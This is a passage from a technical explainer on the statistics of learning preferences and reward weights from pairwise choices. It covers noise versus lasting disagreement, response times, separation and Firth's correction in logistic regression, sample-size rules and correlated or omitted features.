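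A survey that used both price gaps would give some evidence that tastes differ. A single Bradley-Terry driver's log-odds would be five times as large at $5 as at $1, but the pool's are only 3.5 times as large. But one driver who chose less carefully when the gap was large could produce the same numbers, so the evidence depends on assuming that drivers choose equally carefully at both gaps.

Mixed logit models use such clues by assuming a shape for the distribution of weights across people, often a multivariate normal. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports that this choice has been criticized because much of the apparent variation in weights may be variation in noise, which raises or lowers all of a person's weights together. The paper's model allows both kinds of variation and includes the noise-only and mixed logit models as special cases.

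### Lasting disagreement or noise

Suppose 70% of labels favor one reply. Everyone may lean toward it but choose inconsistently, or 70% of people may always prefer it while the other 30% never do. Some people may also have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which of these explanations the data can distinguish. They code the answers as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance across people of each person's average answer. With one anonymous label per person, a 70/30 split is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.84. The share of people without a strict preference could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, although a larger share lowers the maximum τ.

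Asking the same person twice determines τ, because

P(two different people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

With a 70/30 split, two different people disagree 42% of the time. If individuals asked the same question twice also contradict themselves 42% of the time, all the disagreement is noise. If they never do, it all reflects lasting differences between people, and τ = 0.84. The formula assumes that, given a person's tastes, their two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would make noise look like a lasting preference. A survey can measure how many people have no preference only if it lets them decline to choose.

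In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a program had to decide whether to average disagreement away, personalize, or ask for more information. With only anonymous labels, it did little better than guessing. It reliably made all three decisions only when it had both repeated answers and the option to abstain.

Identifying the full mixture of tastes is harder than measuring τ. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarizes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels can fail to separate groups with different preferences unless the analyst has additional structure or richer feedback. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that it is not fully understood when mixtures of Bradley-Terry models with several options are identifiable.

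Asking people to pick the best of three options can distinguish cases that pairwise choices cannot. Suppose every pair among replies A, B and C splits 50/50. If people's utilities for the three are independent and identically distributed, each reply is the favorite of a third of them. If anyone who likes A likes B almost equally well, C is the favorite of about half.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that when utilities for three or more options have a joint Gaussian distribution, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities. They also prove that best-of-three choices identify both the averages and the correlations, apart from the usual shift and scale. The number of answers their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

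### Inattentive labelers

Noise can also vary from question to question. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as

η + βΔ

Here Δ is the reward difference the person would perceive after careful thought, β is the attention they give the question, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for the more familiar format. Even when η is zero, the choices identify only the product βΔ. A 50/50 split may mean that two replies are equally good or that nobody noticed an error in one of them.

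A β that is the same for every question rescales all the weights without changing the trade-off ratios, but a β that varies between questions can change them. Suppose the first driver's survey varies one feature at a time and puts prices in small print. The driver gives price questions less attention, so β is half as large for them as for time questions. The fitted cost weight then shrinks from −0.4 to −0.2, and the apparent value of a minute doubles to 50 cents.

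Low attention also makes each answer less informative. Xing proves that when βΔ is small, the number of labels needed to tell which option is better grows in proportion to 1/(βΔ)², so halving attention quadruples it.

To see how much people differ, Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. The slope relating that difference to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, a factor of six. The slope reflects attention, effort and eyesight, and judging angles is not the same as expressing a preference. Still, if a preference survey had the same range of slopes, weights fitted separately for two people with identical tastes could differ sixfold.

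In the same experiment, response times gave more information than choices about the size of the difference. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the largest differences.

### Adding data on strength and level

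Several recent methods collect more than a choice between two options. The anchor labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* show whether a single reply clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal quantiles of the shares that clear each bar, the reply's average reward r and spread s follow from its Gaussian model:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

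With bars at 0 and 1, a reply that clears the lower bar 84% of the time and the upper bar 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. A reply that clears the lower bar only 69% of the time and the upper bar 50% of the time has the same average but a spread of 2. The gap between the bars provides a unit of measurement, which comparisons lack, so two groups' rewards are comparable if both groups understand the bars in the same way.

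The gains were uneven. With one set of anchor labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for Bradley-Terry to 80.4% after training on the MultiPref dataset, but on a second benchmark it fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The anchor labels came from a language model, so part of the gain may reflect information from that model.

Graded labels record how much better one option is, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fits these labels with an ordered logit model, which estimates the reward differences at which people move from one grade to the next. Doubling the noise would halve both the fitted weights and these thresholds, so weights divided by a threshold can be compared between groups even if their noise differs, provided that "slightly better" means the same to both groups.

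On RewardBench, their main model made 35% fewer errors than plain Bradley-Terry (282 against 433). The average size of an error also fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but this is harder to interpret because the two models' rewards may be on different scales. The model had the best overall score in 7 of 12 tests against simpler ways of using the grades. However, *When Less Is More* (2025) finds that reducing graded comparisons to binary ones can recover a ranking faster when the signal is weak relative to the noise.

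Response times require no extra effort from the person. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence accumulates at an average rate equal to the reward difference, plus random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at +a or −a and triggers a choice. Ignoring the times gives Bradley-Terry again. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the identity

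reward difference = (average choice)/(average response time)

which holds when a = 1 and choices are coded as +1 and −1. With reward differences of 2 and 4, people choose the better option 98.2% and 99.97% of the time, which a small sample can hardly distinguish. The average response time, however, falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25 in the model's units. For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that their estimates have lower variance than estimates from choices alone, and the advantage grows exponentially with the size of the reward differences. If the barrier is unknown, the identity gives the reward difference divided by a, so a cautious person's weights look smaller than a hasty person's.

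Response times can also recover the average weights of a mixed population. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each choice by a function of its response time, chosen so that the product equals the person's reward difference on average. An ordinary linear regression of these products on the difference vectors then estimates the average weights, even if each anonymous person answers only once. The method assumes that everyone has the same barrier and estimates it from the response times. In simulations and in data from an experiment on choices between sooner and later payments, it did about as well as a version given the barrier. The error of the choice-only fit stopped shrinking as data accumulated.

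Evidence from language-model training is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, because some people are faster than others. In simulations, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, real response times didn't help, possibly because annotators also had to rate and justify their choices during the timed period. Using annotators' statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Using agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but this requires four answers per pair.

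## What happens to the fit when comparisons are few

Many projects can't collect four answers per pair. With only a few plain choices, the Bradley-Terry fit may have no finite solution. When it does have one, the weights tend to be too large and their reported standard errors too small.

### Answers that some weights explain perfectly

The second driver's two answers are an example when the weights are fit by ordinary logistic regression, which does not fix their sum. Let sᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one in comparison i. In minutes and dollars saved, s₁ = (3, −1) for the trade the driver accepted and s₂ = (−1, 2) for the one they refused. With weights w, the model gives each recorded answer the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·sᵢ)).

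With weights of 3/7 per minute and 4/7 per dollar, w·s is 5/7 for both answers, and their joint likelihood is 45%. Multiplying both weights by 5 raises it to 95%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99.8%. Scaling both weights up further always raises the likelihood, so it has no maximum.

A finite fit exists if and only if the answers overlap, which means that every nonzero weight vector predicts at least one answer correctly and at least one incorrectly. *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) derives this condition, given here as restated in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018). If some weight vector has w·sᵢ > 0 for every comparison, or equivalently if the feasible set is not empty, the answers show complete separation.

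In quasi-complete separation, some weight vector never predicts the wrong answer but scores both options equally in some comparisons. Suppose a driver gives contradictory answers about time and cost, but takes the toll-free route in every pair where only one route has a toll. The toll weight then goes to minus infinity while the time and cost weights stay finite. In the limit, the model predicts the driver's choices in those toll pairs with certainty, so the pairs do not affect the time and cost weights. Rare yes-or-no features often cause this in small datasets, because a few consistent answers are enough.

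Fitting software usually returns numbers anyway. The standard algorithm, Newton's method, improves the weights step by step. In the two-answer example, each step after the first few adds about 1 to the log-odds of both answers, so the reported weights depend on when the algorithm stops:

| Steps from zero | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Standard error of minute weight | Implied value of a minute |
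|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 75 cents |
| 10 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 121 | 75 cents |
| 20 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 18,000 | 75 cents |

*No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) points out that programs can report very different weights for the same answers because they use different stopping rules. In this example, the trade-off ratio stays at 75 cents, which makes it look reliable, but every value between 33 cents and $2 also explains both answers perfectly. The standard errors are misleading too, because they grow so much faster than the weights that time would fail a significance test even though it helps predict every answer.

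### A linear program that detects separation

An analyst can test for separation before fitting anything. Candès and Sur use a linear program, which without an intercept is

maximize Σᵢ w·sᵢ, subject to w·sᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every j

Setting all the weights to zero satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is never negative. If it is positive, the solution makes no errors and gets at least one answer strictly right, so the answers show complete or quasi-complete separation. If it is zero and the difference vectors span all d dimensions, the answers overlap and the fit is finite. The limits on wⱼ only keep the maximum finite.

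For the driver's two answers, the program maximizes 2w₁ + w₂ and returns w = (1, 1) with a value of 3. Suppose the driver then refuses a trade that saves 4 more minutes but 1 fewer dollar, having earlier accepted 3 minutes on the same terms. This adds s₃ = (−4, 1), and only w = (0, 0) satisfies all three constraints. Because the answers now contradict each other, the fit is finite, with weights of 0.27 per minute and 1.30 per dollar. The implied value of a minute falls from 75 to 21 cents, so one answer can still change the trade-off ratio by a factor of more than three.

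The R package *detectseparation* implements a similar program by Kjell Konis. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2024) note in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* that such programs can be slow when n or d is large, but this is not a concern for a few hundred comparisons. The package's guide, *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression*, also describes refitting the model with more and more steps to check whether any standard error keeps growing, as it does in the table above.

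### How often random answers separate

Each difference vector x defines a boundary in weight space, the set of weights with w·x = 0. The side of the boundary a weight vector lies on determines which option it scores higher. The n boundaries cut weight space into regions, and all the weights in one region predict the same n answers. The number of regions is therefore the number of answer patterns that some weight vector explains perfectly.

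With two features, the boundaries are n lines through the origin, which cut the plane into 2n sectors. Six of the eight possible answer patterns for three comparisons are therefore separable. In d dimensions, a new boundary splits one existing region for each region that the old boundaries form within it. The new boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of regions, C(n, d), satisfies C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1). Cover and Efron, who state the result for systems of inequalities like these, credit Jakob Steiner with counting the regions in two and three dimensions in 1826 and Ludwig Schläfli with extending the count to d dimensions.

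Thomas Cover applied the count to classification in 1965. If a person answers every question by flipping a fair coin, all 2ⁿ patterns are equally likely, so

P(separation) = 2^(1−n) · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The formula holds if every set of d difference vectors is linearly independent or, when n is smaller than d, if all n vectors are.

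| Features | Comparisons | Chance that coin flips separate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 9% |
| 5 | 20 | 1% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 3% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.05% |

With n comparisons and d features, the chance that random answers are separable is 100% when n is at most d and exactly 50% when n is 2d. In the radiology task, which has 29 features and 10 comparisons, any set of answers is separable, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. For large n, NYU's *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximates the chance as the probability that a standard normal variable is below (2d − n)/√n. The chance therefore falls from near 100% to near 0% over a range of a few times √n comparisons, which becomes small relative to n as n grows.

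### Why consistent people separate more often

People who answer according to their preferences contradict themselves less often than a coin does, so separation persists to larger datasets. Candès and Sur calculate how large. They assume that the difference vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and that choices follow the logistic model. Let γ be the standard deviation of w·x across the comparisons. A large γ means that the options usually differ by a lot relative to the noise. As n and d grow with d/n fixed, the probability of a finite fit tends to zero if d/n is above a threshold h(γ), and to one if it is below. The threshold is

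h(γ) = min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ]

Z and X are standard normal variables, and V is X multiplied by an answer of +1 or −1. The answer is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γX)). The threshold is 1/2 when γ = 0, which agrees with Cover's count, and it falls to zero as γ increases without limit.

Evaluating the formula for several values of γ gives the number of comparisons per feature at which a finite fit becomes likely:

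| γ | How often the person picks the better option | Comparisons per feature at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 79% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 87% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 93% | 8.2 |

With five features and 20 comparisons, answers chosen by coin flip are separable only 1% of the time. The answers of a person who picks the better option 87% of the time are slightly below the threshold at four comparisons per feature, so they are about as likely to be separable as not. The transition is gradual with so few features, and the table gives its approximate midpoint.

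Correlation between features does not affect the threshold. Transforming the weights can undo any invertible linear transformation of the features, so such a transformation cannot change whether a weight vector that makes no errors exists. The shape of the feature distribution can affect the threshold, however. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate*, Tang and Ye extend the result from Gaussian to elliptical distributions and find behavior that does not appear in the Gaussian case.

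Separation can occur in a good dataset. Answers from a person who makes no errors usually constrain the trade-off ratios more tightly than answers from a person who makes several. But error-free answers don't show how large the weights are relative to the noise, because any sufficiently large weights are compatible with an error rate near zero.

### Finite weights that are too large

When the answers overlap, the software reports finite weights and standard errors. The standard errors come from the information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak in each direction:

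I(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the fitted weights, and the approximation becomes exact as n grows with d fixed. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested the case where d is a substantial fraction of n. They simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent features and a variance of 5 for w·x, which corresponds to the 79% row in the table above.

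The fitted weights were about 1.5 times the true ones on average, with some scatter, which made predictions overconfident. For example, inflating a log-odds of 2 to 3 turns a true probability of 88% into a predicted 95%.

In a related setup, half of the true weights were zero. The fitted weights for these irrelevant features had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the textbook formula. The standard errors that R reported for one such weight stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 simulated datasets. The likelihood-ratio test, a standard test of whether a weight is zero, rejected a true zero 10.8% of the time at the 5% level.

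Both problems shrink as d/n falls. The inflation was 17% at ten observations per feature, and it disappears as that ratio grows. The inflation occurs because a flexible fit can fit part of the noise as if it were signal. The fitted weights predict the recorded answers better than the true weights do, so maximizing the likelihood makes the fit more confident, most extremely under separation.

The inflation doesn't bias trade-off ratios much. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, extend the theory to correlated Gaussian features. They prove that in the limit, the fitted weight for feature j is approximately normal, with

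mean α·wⱼ and standard deviation σ/(√n · τⱼ)

where τⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j when all the other features are held constant. The factors α and σ depend only on d/n and γ, so they are the same for every feature. Dividing one weight by another therefore cancels α, and the ratio stays centered close to its true value, provided that the weight in the denominator is well away from zero.

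The extra variance does not cancel in a trade-off ratio. In the simulation with 800 features, dividing the spread of 4.75 by the inflation factor of 1.5 leaves about 3.2, which is still 19% above the textbook value of 2.66. Standard formulas therefore tend to give intervals for these ratios that are too narrow. The spread is even larger for a feature that the others nearly determine, because its τⱼ is small.

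These results are for large d. The smallest problem in which Sur and Candès checked the inflation factor had 200 features, while a preference dataset may have ten. Van Smeden and colleagues simulated datasets with one to four features and also found that the fitted weights were too large. With two features, and with the rarer outcome occurring 6 to 10 times per feature, the average inflation was 8% and the worst case was 31%. For a particular set of ten features, an analyst can estimate the inflation by assuming plausible weights, keeping the actual difference vectors, and repeatedly generating answers from the Bradley-Terry model and refitting. The results should include the share of simulated datasets that were separable, because any average over the rest leaves out the most consistent answers.

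### Firth's correction

David Firth proposed a correction in 1993 that reduces the inflation and always gives finite weights. Instead of the log-likelihood ℓ(w), it maximizes

ℓ(w) + ½ log det I(w)

The second term comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in Bayesian statistics that doesn't depend on the units of the features. If an analyst switches from minutes to hours, the determinant changes by a constant factor, so the predictions stay the same.

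The penalty keeps the weights finite because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest when pᵢ = 1/2 and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. If the weights grew without limit, log det I(w) would go to minus infinity, while ℓ(w) can never exceed zero. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the estimates are always finite and that the penalty pulls the predicted probabilities toward one half. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz note that this requires only that the features have full rank. They also explain that for a fixed number of features, the bias of Firth's estimate shrinks as 1/n², compared with 1/n for the ordinary fit.

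A case with one feature shows what the correction does. Suppose a person answers the same question n times, the options differ by one unit of the feature, and the person picks the higher one k times. The ordinary estimate is log(k/(n − k)), which is infinite if k = n. Firth's estimate is

log( (k + ½)/(n − k + ½) )

which is what the ordinary formula would give after adding half an answer to each side. With ten answers and a true weight of 1, the average of this estimate over all possible outcomes is 1.00.

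In the two-answer example, the driver's weights after the correction are 0.66 per minute and 0.88 per dollar, so the model predicts each answer with 75% probability. The value of a minute is still 75 cents, and the correction does not make that figure more certain. The standard error of the minute weight is 1.03, which is larger than the weight.

Van Smeden and colleagues found that the correction removed nearly all the bias in their simulations. With two features and 6 to 10 occurrences of the rarer outcome per feature, it cut the average inflation from 8.4% to 0.4% and the mean squared error from 0.169 to 0.125. They paired the correction with profile-likelihood intervals, which follow the shape of the penalized likelihood instead of assuming symmetry. Their 90% intervals contained the true weight close to 90% of the time.

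The correction can shrink the weights too much when most datasets are separable. With ten answers in the one-feature case, the estimate cannot exceed log(10.5/0.5), or about 3.04. The estimates average 2.5 when the true weight is 3, and 3.0 when it is 5. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz found the same pattern in a large simulation with many features, where the weights were nearly unbiased if a finite ordinary fit exists and too small if it doesn't. They conjecture that the weights all shrink by a common factor, and estimate a formula for it. With 2.5 comparisons per feature and a person who picks the better option 87% of the time, the formula implies that the weights average about two-thirds of their true size. A common factor would leave trade-off ratios centered, but the formula requires γ, which is hard to estimate from separable answers.

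Firth's correction also can't be used when the difference vectors don't span all d dimensions. The determinant of the information matrix is then zero for every w, so the penalty is infinite everywhere. For this reason, an analyst would need a different penalty for the radiology task with 10 comparisons, such as the ridge penalty on squared weights.

### Rules for how many comparisons to collect

Medical researchers often use a rule of ten events per variable, where an event is an occurrence of the rarer of two outcomes. Under this rule, a model with five features needs at least 50 cases of the rarer outcome. Van Smeden and colleagues compare three simulation studies that tested the rule. Peduzzi and colleagues supported it, but Vittinghoff and McCulloch considered it too strict because severe problems appeared mainly at two to four events per variable. Courvoisier and colleagues found substantial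 problems even above ten.

Van Smeden and colleagues ran 465 scenarios of their own and traced much of the disagreement to how each study handled separation. The ten-answer example shows how much a few datasets can change the average. If the true weight is 1, all ten answers agree 4.4% of the time. The average fitted weight is 1.04 if these datasets are dropped, but 1.87 if they are kept with a fitted weight of 20, where the software happened to stop. Van Smeden and colleagues conclude that the evidence for any such rule is weak, since the bias also depends on total sample size and on how strongly the features affect the outcome. Sur and Candès reject the rule for models with many features.

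The rule of ten events per variable has a further problem with pairwise comparisons, because the order of the options in each pair is arbitrary. If an analyst always lists the chosen option first, one of the two outcomes never occurs and the rule counts zero events, even though the likelihood is unchanged. If the order is random, about half of the answers favor the first option, so the rule requires roughly 20 comparisons per feature.

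Market researchers have a different rule for conjoint surveys, in which people choose between product descriptions. Orme (2010), in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*, credits it to Richard Johnson:

(respondents × questions per respondent × options per question) / c ≥ 500

where c is the largest number of levels of any attribute (three brands count as three levels). The rule ensures that each level appears at least 500 times. For two-option questions and up to four levels, it requires 1,000 comparisons in total, and it applies to a single weight vector for everyone. Orme warns that researchers use it to justify samples that are too small, and recommends 1,000 appearances where possible. It is still in use: *Preferences for postpartum pelvic floor muscle rehabilitation among pregnant women* applies it to arrive at a minimum of 67 respondents.

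Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek (2023), in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, compared several sample-size rules with exact calculations for 5,199 simulated surveys. Depending on the rule, 20% to 40% of the surveys would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting their hardest-to-estimate weight. The rules did worst when that weight was below 0.2. Assele and colleagues propose 150 choices per parameter as a simple alternative, which reduced but did not eliminate the shortfalls. In their regression, the numbers of options, questions, levels and parameters together explained only 9% of the variation in the ratio of standard error to weight. That ratio determines the required sample size, so no rule based on those four counts alone can be accurate.

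The exact calculation uses the specific questions and a guess at the weights. de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare*, set it out step by step. The analyst computes the information matrix for one respondent who answers every question, inverts it, and takes the diagonal entry vⱼ for the weight of interest. The required number of respondents is then

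N > ( (z₁ + z₂) · √vⱼ / wⱼ )²

z₁ is 1.64 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a weight half as large requires four times as many respondents.

Suppose every driver in a group has the first driver's weights, −0.1 per minute and −0.4 per dollar. Each says whether they would pay $2 to save 10 minutes, $4 to save 10 minutes, $4 to save 20 minutes, and $3 to save 5 minutes. Detecting the cost weight takes 26 drivers, and detecting the time weight takes 30, or 120 comparisons. The rule of ten events per variable would require only about 40 comparisons for two features, but 40 would give just a 43% chance of detecting the time weight. Even with 120, the expected Fieller interval for the value of a minute runs from 15 to 36 cents. A narrower range requires a sample size calculated for the ratio, since the formula above is only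 for testing whether a weight differs from zero.

The number of respondents needed can vary greatly between weights in the same survey. In an example from De Bekker-Grob and colleagues, a survey on osteoporosis drugs asks each person 16 questions. Three respondents are enough to detect the effect of nausea, but 190 are needed to detect whether patients prefer a monthly tablet to an injection every four months.

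They also compared the predicted standard errors with those from an actual survey of 117 patients and judged them quite similar. This is fair for most weights, but the actual standard error was 60% larger than predicted for nausea and twice as large as predicted for the choice of any drug over none. The prediction treats the answers as independent and the patients as having the same weights, so differences between patients may explain part of the gap. It also relies on the textbook variance, which is too small when there are few comparisons per feature.

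Sawtooth Software's *Sample Size Rule of Thumb for Choice-Based Conjoint (CBC)* describes a way to check sample size without guessing the weights. The researcher generates random answers to the planned questions, fits the model, and sees whether the standard errors are below 0.05. In a two-option survey, random answers make every pᵢ close to one half, where each answer carries the most information. Respondents with real preferences will produce larger standard errors from the same questions, so the check can show that a survey is too small but not that it is large enough.

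## How correlated features make individual weights unstable

Random answers give the smallest standard errors that a set of questions allows, and even these can be large if two features tend to differ together. If a driver nearly always chooses between a quick, short route and a slow, long one, the choices reveal a dislike of slow, long routes but little about whether the driver dislikes the time or the distance.

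### From the likelihood to the variance of the weights

The gradient of the log-likelihood is Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ. The gradient of pᵢ with respect to w is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ, so the log-likelihood's matrix of second derivatives is −I(w), where I(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ is the information matrix introduced earlier. A small step δ from the peak therefore lowers the log-likelihood by about ½ δᵀIδ.

The fitted weights ŵ make the gradient zero. Expanding the gradient around the true weights w gives

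ŵ − w ≈ I(w)⁻¹ Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

Each answer yᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the answers are independent, the sum on the right has variance I(w), so the fitted weights have variance I⁻¹ · I · I⁻¹ = I⁻¹.

When w is close to zero, every pᵢ is close to 1/2 and every pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is close to 1/4. Let S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ be the second-moment matrix of the difference vectors. Then

I ≈ (n/4) S and Var(ŵ) ≈ (4/n) S⁻¹

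This is a best case, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) never exceeds 1/4.

### Time and distance with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose a route planner uses trip time and trip distance, scaled so that the differences in each have a variance of one. The differences have a correlation of 0.9, and a driver answers 100 questions. Then S has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and

Var(ŵ) ≈ (4/100) · 1/(1 − 0.81) · [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

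Each estimated weight has a variance of 0.21, and their covariance is −0.19, so the errors nearly cancel in the sum of the weights but add up in the difference. Instead of the best case, the last column of the table shows a driver whose true weights are both −1, with differences assumed to be normally distributed. This driver picks the better route about 77% of the time.

| Quantity | Standard error, no correlation | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.9, true weights of −1 |
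|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Difference between the weights | 0.28 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

The answers determine the sum of the two weights but barely constrain how that sum is divided between them. In the best case, moving 0.5 from one weight to the other leaves the likelihood at 54% of its peak, while adding 0.5 to both weights divides the likelihood by about 140,000.

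If both fitted weights for the driver in the last column are −1, their sum is almost five standard errors from zero. Yet neither weight differs significantly from zero, and the 95% Fieller set for the trade-off ratio includes every positive number. The driver clearly dislikes slow, long routes, but the data don't determine how many extra kilometers the driver would accept to save a minute.

Correlation between features doesn't hurt predictions for pairs similar to those in the data. The squared error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over pairs with the same second-moment matrix S, is 4d/n in the best case, whatever the correlation. With two features and 100 answers, the typical error is 0.28. But the standard error is 0.89 for a pair that the data rarely cover, such as one in which a route is a unit faster but a unit longer. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source therefore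 can't reveal the problem.

### Eigenvalues, condition numbers and variance inflation factors

With more features, the eigenvectors of S show which combinations of weights the data determine. If v is an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue λ, the combination v·ŵ has a variance of about 4/(nλ). In the example, the eigenvalue is 1.9 for the direction (1, 1)/√2 and 0.1 for (1, −1)/√2.

The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here 19. It is the ratio of the variances of the worst- and best-determined combinations of weights. Some software reports its square root, 4.4. The condition number also depends on the features' units. Converting the time feature from minutes to hours, which divides it by 60, raises the condition number from 19 to about 19,000 without changing any prediction. Analysts should therefore put the features on a common scale before calculating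 it.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) of feature j does not depend on units:

VIFⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variation that a linear regression on the other features explains. Here it is 0.81, so the VIF is 5.3. The driver would have to answer about 530 questions to determine each weight as precisely as 100 questions would if the features were uncorrelated.

The VIF multiplies the variance that a weight's estimate would have if the features were uncorrelated. That variance depends on the number of comparisons, so a VIF above 5 or 10, which analysts often treat as a warning, doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is imprecise. The best-case standard error of each weight is 0.046 with 10,000 comparisons and a VIF of 5.3, but 0.52 with 15 comparisons and no correlation.

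Pairwise correlations are a poor substitute for VIFs because one feature can depend on several others at once. The five category probabilities in the chatbot example could have pairwise correlations of only −0.25, but since they sum to one, every VIF is infinite.

### Correlation within pairs

The stability of the weights depends on the correlation between features in the difference vectors, which may be very different from their correlation across options. Suppose a route's time and distance each equal the length of the trip (variance 9) plus independent variation between routes (variance 1). Across all routes, their correlation is 9/10. But if the driver always compares two routes for the same trip, the trip's length cancels, and the differences are uncorrelated. An analyst who checked only the correlation across routes would wrongly expect it to make the weights unstable.

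Length and detail can also be uncorrelated across the whole dataset but strongly correlated within pairs. This could happen if longer replies to the same prompt are more detailed, but prompts that call for long replies tend to call for less detail. If people compare options drawn independently from one pool, the two correlations are equal on average.

The calculation should also use S as defined above, without subtracting the mean. Swapping the two options in a pair leaves xxᵀ unchanged but changes the mean. An ordinary correlation coefficient or a VIF from a regression with an intercept can therefore depend on which option the analyst listed first.

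### When a relevant feature is missing

If correlated features are all in the model and the model is right, more comparisons eventually separate their weights. If one is missing, they don't. Chang (2014), in *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors*, works out what the fit then approaches. Split the true weights into w₁ for the included features and w₂ for the omitted ones, and split the second-moment matrix in the same way. For normally distributed features, the fitted weights converge to

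c · (w₁ + S₁₁⁻¹S₁₂w₂)

The term S₁₁⁻¹S₁₂ contains the slopes from regressing the omitted features on the included ones. The positive number c is the same for every included feature, so it cancels in trade-off ratios. The formula holds for logistic, probit and least-squares fits, with a different c for each.

Suppose the true weights on time and distance are both −1 and the designer leaves out distance. The learned time weight then approaches c(−1 − 0.9), or about −1.84, because it also includes the effect of the part of distance that time predicts. The rest of distance acts as extra choice noise, which makes the factor c slightly less than one.

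Omitting a feature can also reverse the sign of another feature's weight. Suppose that faster routes tend to cost more, with a correlation of −0.6 between the differences in time and cost. The driver's true weights are −0.5 on time and −1 on cost. If the model leaves out cost, the time weight approaches a positive multiple of −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. This wrongly implies that the driver prefers longer trips, and more data only make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

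*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated task in which a robot feeds a patient, with preferences that depended partly on whether food stayed on the spoon. When the reward model could observe the food, the robot trained on it succeeded 97% of the time. When the model couldn't observe the food, it put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and some on a joint angle and arm movements that had no bearing on the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the learned reward.

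### Spurious features in recorded preferences

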